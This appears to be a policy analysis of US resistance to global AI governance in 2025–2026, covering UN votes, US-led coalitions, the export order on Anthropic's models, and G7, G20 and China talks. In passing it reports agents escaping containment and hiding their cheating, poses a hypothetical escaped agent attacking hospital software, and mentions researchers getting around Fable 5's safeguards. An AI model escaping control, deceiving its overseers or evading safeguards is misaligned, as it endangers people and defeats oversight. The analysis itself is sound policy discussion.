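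In February, Lovelace had told the UN to concentrate on its core missions and put peace and security first. That argument also looked weaker after this meeting, because the Security Council is the UN body responsible for peace and security, and Kratsios warned it, too, about drifting toward governance. The administration therefore objects to more than a poor choice of UN forum. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized the meeting as an American rejection of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance.

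### The Russian draft of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. The next day, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a much smaller proposal. The UN's press release is dated November 25, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result shortly before midnight on November 24, New York time.

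Russia had drafted the text. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft's 13 paragraphs leave out military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The draft also supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Much of this already matched the stated positions of most European governments.

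The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant and Sputnik report 42. The figure of 47 is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 countries, and two other votes reported from the same meeting totaled 183 and 184.

Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected on procedural grounds, saying the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and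 Switzerland also voted against it.

The United States gave a different reason, saying the draft favored particular technologies and approaches over others. EconoTimes does not mention the charge of overreach that Lovelace made in February, but its report is short and may have left it out.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries were using pretexts to delay important decisions, and that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. His explanation does not fit the EU very well. European governments had joined the consensus that created the panel and the Dialogue, and the EU had welcomed the panel's members in February, so they had little reason to delay two bodies that were already at work. They did have a reason to keep Russia from shaping the review of those bodies, though none of them is reported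 to have said so.

The November vote is therefore poor evidence that the United States stands alone on AI at the UN. Gold had argued in September that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments, but in November the United States voted with most of the world's rich democracies. The vote is equally poor evidence that those countries had adopted the American view. They opposed a Russian text about the panel and the Dialogue, and many of them had supported the panel itself in February. The February vote is a much better measure of support for the American position, because the United States chose the question and gave its reasons.

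Not all developing countries supported Russia's draft, either. It won 79 votes, compared with 117 for the panel's members. Mexico voted in favor but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poorer countries take part properly in the Dialogue's second session. Neither Russia's draft nor the American vote against it addressed this practical complaint.

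The administration also votes against many UN texts that have nothing to do with AI, so some of its opposition to the panel and the Dialogue is probably opposition to the UN itself. At the same meeting, the United States voted against a text on international trade, which passed 134 to 3. It also opposed one on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings hosted in Tehran. A year earlier, only the United States and Argentina had opposed a general text on information technology for development (United Nations, 2025).

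The full General Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. A later decision, on whether to continue the Global Dialogue, is more important. The Assembly has authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and any session after that will need a new resolution. The United States could let that resolution pass without objecting, as it did in August 2025, or ask for another vote.

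## The case against central control, and the objections to it

The General Assembly will soon have to decide whether the Global Dialogue continues after May 2027. The American position will depend partly on whether Washington's reasons for rejecting "centralized control" also count against a yearly meeting. No official has set those reasons out as a single argument, but speeches and documents since 2025 contain five premises:

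1. **An international body would slow innovation through bureaucracy.** In New Delhi in February 2026, AFP reported, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control."
2. **It would override national sovereignty and free speech.** In September 2025 Kratsios promised to safeguard "the independence and sovereignty of nations." Two months earlier, in its AI Action Plan, the administration had accused international efforts of promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values."
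3. **China and others would use it to shape the rules or restrain the leader.** The Action Plan also warns of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over such efforts.
4. **The risks are speculative, or national law can handle them.** Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" in 2025. A year later he told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report.
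5. **Like-minded states can do the useful work without these costs.** At a meeting of Pacific Rim ministers, recorded in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he promoted exports of complete American AI packages to "allies and partners worldwide."

The first three premises describe drawbacks, and the last two explain why the United States would lose little by staying out. All five apply to an IAEA-style agency but much less to a scientific panel or an incident alert.

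### Bureaucracy and innovation

The UN is slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote after the Security Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams." But a slow institution delays developers only if they have to wait for its permission. An international licensing authority could hold up a new model for months, but nobody needs the UN scientific panel's approval, and a company can report an accident while it carries on with other work.

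National governments can also interrupt AI, sometimes abruptly. In June 2026, US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), and no UN body has ever done anything comparable.

### Sovereignty and free speech

No international body could override American law without American consent. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and a treaty would need the Senate's approval. Replying to Kratsios in 2025, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it "a misrepresentation" to suggest that the UN was getting into regulation, which he said stays with "sovereign jurisdictions," according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

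The worry about free speech has a better basis. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes an AI safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that includes a category for "sensitive politics," such as territorial sovereignty. If an international standard adopted that definition of safety, a model could fail for answering frankly about Taiwan. This is a good reason to oppose international rules on what models may say, but not to oppose testing whether a model can hack a power station or warning others that one has done so.

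The sovereignty premise also raises a problem for the administration's own offer, because a country that builds its public services on American models depends on the US government even if it doesn't answer to a UN agency. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts global governance with "real AI sovereignty," by which Kratsios meant owning and using the best technology. Four months later, foreign users of the two models lost access because of a decision in Washington. Guyana and Somalia had warned of "digital colonialism" in the 2025 debate.

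### Chinese influence over the rules

Chinese influence is the best documented of the three drawbacks. In the 2025 debate, China's deputy foreign minister condemned "high fences around a small yard," a reference to American export controls. He also called for norms and standards developed through international consensus. CSIS expects that this would dilute American influence. A body with authority to write rules might well try to weaken the chip controls.

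China can do much less through a panel that writes no rules, and this one's 40 members include as many Americans as Chinese. Incident alerts are harder to defend, because China would learn about American failures and perhaps about weaknesses it could exploit. The administration itself proposed such a channel to Beijing, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable.

The Action Plan also includes the goal to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies," which is difficult to do from outside them. CSIS concluded that Kratsios meant to shrink the role of international bodies rather than lead them, which would counter China's influence only if other governments lost interest too.

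### Speculative risks and national law

Premise 4 combines two claims that need to be tested separately. The claim that the risks are speculative is still arguable for human extinction, but it no longer holds for cyberattacks. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* says that companies' agents escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating, and that a person who did the same would have committed crimes.

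Whether national law is enough depends on where the danger comes from. The June shutdown showed that Washington can take an American company's model offline everywhere, but it can't do the same to a model run by a foreign company or one that people have already downloaded. The newsletter Nonzero, in *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, objected that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a bioweapon developed abroad with AI. Trump's own 2025 proposal for addressing that danger, an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, was international.

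In September 2026, Trump said he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" but promised that "we will be very careful," ABC News reported. Other governments have no way to check whether he keeps that promise.

### Cooperation among like-minded states

The best evidence for premise 5 is how quickly the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3. But most of the partnerships the administration promotes have a different purpose. Kratsios talked to the APEC ministers about exports. Helberg, presenting a declaration at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction, according to Prokerala. These partnerships may be useful, but supplying an ally with chips doesn't give it a way to learn that an agent has escaped. The allies that want to cooperate on safety have been organizing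 without Washington. Twenty governments called for an oversight body in September, an idea that Hallas compared to a proposal from Anthropic, and the Paris Call followed in November. The United States joined neither effort, which makes the premise less convincing.

A coalition also leaves out the countries that worry its members most. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* responds to a proposal by Amodei and argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, "governance cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition." The institute wants a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, in which the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. Most of those states have little computing power, so they could contribute more to reporting incidents than to testing models.

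### What supporters of the speeches can say

The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* summarizes Paul Steidler's defense of Kratsios's 2025 speech to the UN, which Steidler admired for its "respectful but firm tone." According to the summary, Kratsios told the UN that it would not dictate American policy and reminded it who was "driving the AI train globally." Meta also sided with the White House at the Global Dialogue's launch and encouraged other countries to follow the Action Plan.

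There is a serious argument in Steidler's point, though it sounds like a boast. Because the United States has most of the computing power, strict limits on training would fall mainly on American companies. Most of the governments voting for such limits would lose very little directly, so they may well vote for limits that are too strict. But those governments also bear some of the risk, as the Australian case showed.

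Opponents of central control can also answer the objection that the panel and the Dialogue have no power, because Kratsios's 2026 warning about drift was partly about what these bodies could become. He had some grounds for the warning, since Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council that same day for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). The panel had declined in July to recommend policies, but a skeptic could reasonably doubt that its science will stay separate from Bengio's politics.

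Climate policy is a useful test of the drift argument. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments created in 1988, has no power to make rules, but its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate treaty of 1992. So scientific assessment can lead to binding commitments, though governments still had to negotiate the treaty and the US Senate had to approve it. The United States could likewise take part in the AI panel's work and later refuse a treaty, but it would face more pressure to accept one. That pressure is probably the panel's main drawback.

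### Influence and the Chinese-led organization

Wong and Fedasiuk share the administration's view of China but, unlike the administration, want the United States to take part in international frameworks and shape them. They argue that a country that sets standards gives its own companies an advantage. If Chinese standards spread, Chinese developers would find it easier to export their models, while American developers would face higher costs and awkward political choices.

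American experience offers some support for this. In 2024 Biden's diplomats got China to change its General Assembly resolution before they accepted it. In the safety-institute network, other members built their testing guide largely on an American draft. But the United States changed nothing when it opposed the scientific panel's members in February 2026.

The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization is the clearest case of a rival building an institution without the United States. China proposed it in July 2025, and it now includes 29 countries.

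China's organization is weaker evidence of lost American influence than it first appears. China would probably have pursued its own body whatever Washington did. It proposed the organization two months before Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN, and it had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, when Biden's diplomats were active in every major forum. Membership is also modest. More than 140 countries sponsored China's 2024 resolution, and most of them have not joined the organization, although sponsoring a resolution is much easier than joining a body and the number of members could grow.

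Membership is also weak evidence of whose rules the members follow. Governments copying Chinese testing requirements into their laws or purchasing contracts would be better evidence of Chinese influence. CSIS describes the results of China's heavy investment in existing standards bodies as mixed. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's efforts may have been more performance than substance, but expect Beijing to gain diplomatically anyway.

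American allies may fill more of the gap than China. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The United States has used its own presidency in 2026 to argue against new oversight bodies, so its closest partner could soon use the same forum for the opposite purpose.

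### What the Security Council heard on September 23, 2026

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Council for international action, but most of their requests were for measures much weaker than central control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of these requests.

| Request | Made by | How far the American premises answer it |
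|---|---|---|
| Licenses for frontier AI | Bengio | Strongly, if an international body issues them |
| A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting | Bengio | Barely |
| Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Altman | Partly, since China could influence them |
| Fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats | Altman | Barely, apart from the danger of telling rivals too much |
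| Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop bioweapons | Amodei | Hardly at all |
| Systems to evaluate models and verify commitments | Amodei | Strongly, if inspectors need access to companies |
| Common tests, and notification of incidents important to global security | Amodei | Partly for the tests, barely for notification |

Licensing, which sounds like the most drastic request, would not necessarily require an international authority. A government could license AI companies under its own laws, as national regulators license nuclear power plants. The premises about sovereignty and China would then have little force, although the administration could still object that licensing would directly slow some developers.

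Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made bioweapons is close to what Trump said he wanted in 2025. Verifying it would be difficult because someone would have to examine models or the computers that train them. Altman also wanted countries to be able to compare evidence and verify compliance, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike in his 2023 Senate testimony, he concentrated on standards and reporting. He added that the standards should not lock in incumbents, a concern Vance had raised in Paris.

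Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman reminding the Council that rival countries had cooperated before "in the face of a powerful new technology." He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Critics had reason to be skeptical, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for the industry to pace its development, and both had released new models in the week since. The releases cast doubt on how far the companies would slow down voluntarily, but they don't weaken the case for outside rules and may strengthen it.

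Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents did, a stricter disclosure rule than any in American policy. He also criticized fear-based narratives about AI and wanted more open-source tools, so he agreed with Kratsios about the tone of the debate.

Kratsios's refusal of new global structures answers licensing by an international body and perhaps verification. It leaves incident reporting mostly unanswered.

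### One cyberattack under four arrangements

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it. The agent exploits an unknown flaw in hospital software and locks staff out of patient records in the United States, Germany, Ghana and China. Someone has to stop it. Hospitals that it hasn't reached need a warning, and engineers need its activity logs to repair the flaw. The Chinese government also needs to learn that this was an accident and not an American attack.

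Under national law alone, the US government can probably stop the agent fastest, because the company and its computers are within its reach. It can also demand the logs and punish the company later. Germany and Ghana can investigate the damage on their own territory, but they can't compel an American company to hand over its logs within a weekend. If neither the company nor Washington tells them what happened, their hospitals may spend days working it out. Premise 4 is therefore true of stopping the agent, but not of warning everyone else.

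With a bilateral alert like the one Washington proposed to Beijing, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that the agent had escaped by accident. That could prevent retaliation, which may be the most valuable thing any of the four arrangements could do. China might not believe the message, especially without the logs, but silence would look worse. German and Ghanaian hospitals would not benefit unless one of the two governments passed the warning on.

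Suppose Germany belongs to a coalition with the United States and Ghana does not. American engineers could give the Germans the logs and details of the flaw, because members trust each other with secrets that attackers could use. Together they could probably fix it sooner. Ghana would have to wait for the public announcement, and a compromised hospital there could give the agent a route back into German systems, which illustrates the Toda Peace Institute's objection on a small scale.

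A UN alert could reach Ghana at the same time as Germany. It should leave out the details of any unrepaired flaw, since 193 governments would receive it and some might use the flaw for attacks of their own. A short message could describe the symptoms, advise hospitals to disconnect the software and name a contact for help. The UN's slowness would matter less here than in a negotiation, because governments would have to agree only once, in advance, on the channel and on what counts as an incident.

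Such a channel has a precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The United States joined it. The convention gives nobody the right to inspect American reactors, and the administration's case against central control would hardly apply to an AI version of it.

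The American advantage in this example comes from the company's location. If criminals used a Chinese model that anyone could download instead, no government could switch off every copy. Much like Ghana, the United States would then have to rely on whoever detected the attack first to send a warning.

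## Coalitions led by the United States

The Trump administration's alternative to global institutions is a set of partnerships whose members it chooses. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which announced this approach in July 2025, says that the United States leads the world in data centers, chips and models. The administration wants to turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance" and keep adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. The first two of the plan's seven international measures are to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration apparently expects the exports to help counter that influence, since a country that runs its ministries and hospitals on American systems has less reason to adopt Chinese standards.

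Biden's government had relied more on restriction. In January 2025 it proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips, which angered some allies, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). Trump's administration withdrew those rules that May. But according to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, it would favor sales to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance" and match American export controls against shared adversaries.

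### The export program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order, and the Commerce Department runs it. Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt argued that the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it sells the technology to its allies, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

Groups of companies apply to the program together with a complete, or "full-stack", AI package, which must include everything from chips and data storage to models, security and applications for particular industries. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). If the Commerce Department approves a package, American officials will promote it abroad. The companies may also get faster export licenses and referrals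 for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The first call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026.

A government with few engineers could benefit from a package that already works. It would also depend on American suppliers at every level, and replacing one part might be difficult.

### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States signed memorandums called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea that October. The memorandums cover AI and other fields, such as quantum computing, and none is legally binding.

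All three include work on AI testing. CAISI and the partner country's AI safety institute are supposed to develop better ways to measure what advanced models can do, and the British memorandum adds staff exchanges. This work is the closest the administration's coalition-building comes to the safety-institute network, but it is bilateral.

In December 2025, British officials said that Washington had suspended its memorandum with Britain because of wider trade disagreements. The American and British institutes still tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

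### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain coalition, began on December 12, 2025 with seven governments: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the European Union, joined at the second summit, in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after the summit, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August.

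The founding declaration, which accompanies the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short and cautious. Its signatories "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor", and they create no secretariat, budget or voting procedure.

Members agree in principle to screen investments more carefully, respond together to unfair trade practices, and cooperate in enforcing their controls on sensitive technology. In return, they may get access to American AI. The declaration says members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to every level of AI technology, including frontier models. In an analysis of India's decision to join, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a reversal of Biden's chip rules and noted that no licensing requirements were attached "yet".

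| Arrangement | What partners give | What partners get | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Payment, as customers | Complete AI systems, possibly with US financing | Only the sales contracts |
| Technology Prosperity Deals | Joint research and testing | The same from the United States | No |
| Pax Silica declaration | Help with supply chains and technology controls | A promise to try to provide access, and some projects | No |
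| AI Opportunity statement | Support for light regulation | Possible joint exports and investment | No |

The State Department is also offering grants for a digital platform that would certify shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and move them through customs faster. On July 1, 2026, it invited applications for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, using funds that Congress originally provided under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 semiconductor law. Tanner and colleagues report that the platform will start with a trial in Panama's ports and expand to other members if the trial works.

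Faster customs would help both Panama and the United States. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank, points out that real-time cargo data could help enforce export controls on chips. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the coalition but finds few tangible results so far. Besides the customs project in Panama, the results he lists include a training program with Stanford University and a planned AI industrial park in the Philippines. He notes that critics call the coalition unfocused and centered on the United States, and ask why Canada and Mexico are not in it.

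In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, offered to go further than the customs platform by continuously tracking the location and use of American chips in its data centers, using cryptography instead of periodic audits. It presented the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Neither of the UN's new AI bodies has a comparable way to monitor chips. But while the system would let Washington see what its partners do with American chips, it would not give the partners any information about how American companies train their models.

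In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and raises the question of who will pay for it and supervise it.

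### Innovation sovereignty

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica; Bahrain, for example, had signed only the statement. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" and will explore exporting AI technology together. They also want to widen access to computing power and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders.

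At the summit, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg explained what he meant by "innovation sovereignty." He said that sovereignty in the age of AI is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs," and that trusted partners should each specialize in what they do well. He considered mistaken the view, held by some governments, that a sovereign country should build and control every level of its own technology.

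There is a good economic argument for this. No country, including the United States, makes everything that AI needs, and most would waste a great deal of money trying. However, a country can contribute something essential and still have no control over the finished product. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the leading chipmakers need to produce advanced chips. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica at a summit held while an American order barred Dutch citizens from using two of the best American models.

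Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was blunter than Helberg about the alternatives to the coalition. He told the summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN or in China's new AI organization, Prokerala reported. Many US partners evidently disagree. South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, welcomed the UN scientific panel in February 2026. So did the EU, which joined the coalition in June. They seem to see no contradiction in buying American technology and supporting the UN's work, and nothing in the founding declaration requires them to choose.

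### The order on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to either model.

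The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department based its order partly on the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in playing down the finding, but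 anyone with access to those models could check its claim.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages:

- **June 26:** Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
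- **June 30:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. It was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

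The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. If the department's interpretation stands, the department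 could cut off foreign users of any American model by sending the developer a letter.

The timing was bad for allies. The EU had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the Pax Silica summit opened on June 25, both models were still offline. The next day the government restored Mythos 5 to its first group of trusted partners, all of them American. The Commerce Department was also still accepting proposals for exporting American AI, with a deadline on the day it lifted the order.

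Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Helberg had warned against this conclusion. Chatham House objected that restricting foreign safety institutes and allied cyber defenders would also leave governments with less evidence about dangerous models and less practice working together.

The administration had a reasonable case for being able to stop a model quickly. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. But nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. As written, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but barred a German hospital. A limit on certain uses, or on users in particular countries,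 would have matched the stated danger more closely.

### The lunch at Evian

On June 17, five days after the order, Trump joined other leaders and the heads of leading AI companies for a working lunch at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent and Lutnick also attended. The executives wanted governments to agree on standards for advanced AI, though their requests differed.

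Sam Altman of OpenAI made the most detailed proposal, for an "international forum" that would establish globally accepted testing standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks," and give countries a place to cooperate. He said governments should not leave safety to companies like his, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter," as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which does not quote him describing a particular institution.

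The main public account of the discussion came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a US-led forum for democracies, and that meeting its standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. OpenAI had proposed the forum, so his account of the support for it warrants some caution. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere was vaguer: "I think the consensus was we need something."

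Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that Trump and his officials discussed an American-led effort on standards, but Trump did not commit to one in his public comments. He called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI was "both great and could be bad."

President Emmanuel Macron, the host, welcomed the US government's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order on Anthropic "strictly nationalist." He argued that American companies would lose value if their government could switch off access at will. He said France would cooperate with the United States and also spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

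Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). G20 leaders created the board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it for seven years. It recommends rules for banks and markets, but only national regulators can put them into effect. A similar body for AI could set standards without inspectors or a treaty.

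The G7 leaders did agree on wording that supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and they asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also describes reports of an American-led "trusted partner" program to give selected countries access to the models. But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's existing system for AI developers to report on their safety practices, even though officials had updated it in May.

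The administration then moved away from the forum. In September it asked G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, and in November it did not sign the Paris Call, whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Trump had already accepted wording at Evian that supported common standards for evaluation, so evaluation alone is unlikely to explain why the administration did not sign.

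### The American presidency of the G20

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, which let it shape the group's agenda. The G20 includes China, Russia, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries, so Washington cannot treat it as an alliance. At the ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, the United States used the chair mainly to argue against new institutions.

The G20 was an odd place to make that argument because it had created the Financial Stability Board, Carney's model for the AI forum. American officials were asking it not to do something similar for AI, three months after they had discussed a standards effort at Evian.

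The two positions are easier to reconcile if the administration cares most about who would control the new body. The Evian proposal was for a body of democracies led by the United States, whereas in the G20 China would have a seat and could object to American proposals. The administration may also have changed its mind over the summer, or may never have shared the executives' enthusiasm. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency next, is likely to reopen the question.

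### Would a standards forum be a global AI institution?

Altman's forum would be a global AI institution if it met regularly. It would convene governments, assess evidence about AI and set standards, which are three of the four functions. The UN Global Dialogue and the UN scientific panel each have one. In June the administration was discussing a forum with more functions than the two UN bodies combined, four months after calling those bodies an overreach.

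Pax Silica is a weaker case. It has members and has met regularly, so it counts as a standing arrangement that convenes governments, but it does not assess AI risks or set safety standards. If members adopted G42's chip-tracking system, the coalition would also gain some power to monitor, though without the treaty or neutral inspectors of an IAEA-style agency.

The administration could answer that a forum would not amount to "centralized control" because it would not give orders. That is true of the forum Altman describes but less true of Lehane's version, in which standards would be a way to keep access to frontier models. A government that rejected a formally voluntary standard might then lose access to those models.

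The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, works roughly this way. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted. Brookings recommends similarly enforceable standards for AI, and wants civil society and governments to help write them. Otherwise, it argues, the standards would give companies uniform rules across their markets but governments only the appearance of control.

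Enforcement for American models would probably fall to the Commerce Department, which showed in June that it could cut off foreign users overnight. This would centralize control in Washington. The United States would give up very little sovereignty, while its partners could give up a good deal, which may be why the administration was willing to discuss this idea but rejected a UN role.

The forum's rules would determine how much the partners gave up. If every member had to approve a standard, as in many international bodies, Germany or Japan could block one that served only American companies. If the United States could change the standards or withdraw access alone, the forum would mostly advise Washington. A forum limited to democracies would also have no authority over Chinese models that anyone can download.

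The forum could be useful even without the power to overrule Washington. Its members could agree that a government cutting off a model must warn the others first, explain the danger to their security agencies, and let their safety institutes continue testing. Such a rule would not have prevented the June order, but the EU would have known why it was losing Mythos. It would also be a modest start on the "smooth government-to-government relationship" on AI security that Macron asked for at Evian.

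## Direct talks with China

At Evian in June 2026, Macron asked for a smooth relationship between governments on AI security. Three months later, the Trump administration proposed to China, its main rival, a warning channel for AI accidents. The Biden administration had also talked to China about AI while resisting new bodies at the UN. Such talks are easy to start and to drop because two governments can hold them without a secretariat or anyone else's permission.

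| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| September 20, 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, New York | American proposal for a notification mechanism |
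| September 24, 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Geneva and Lima

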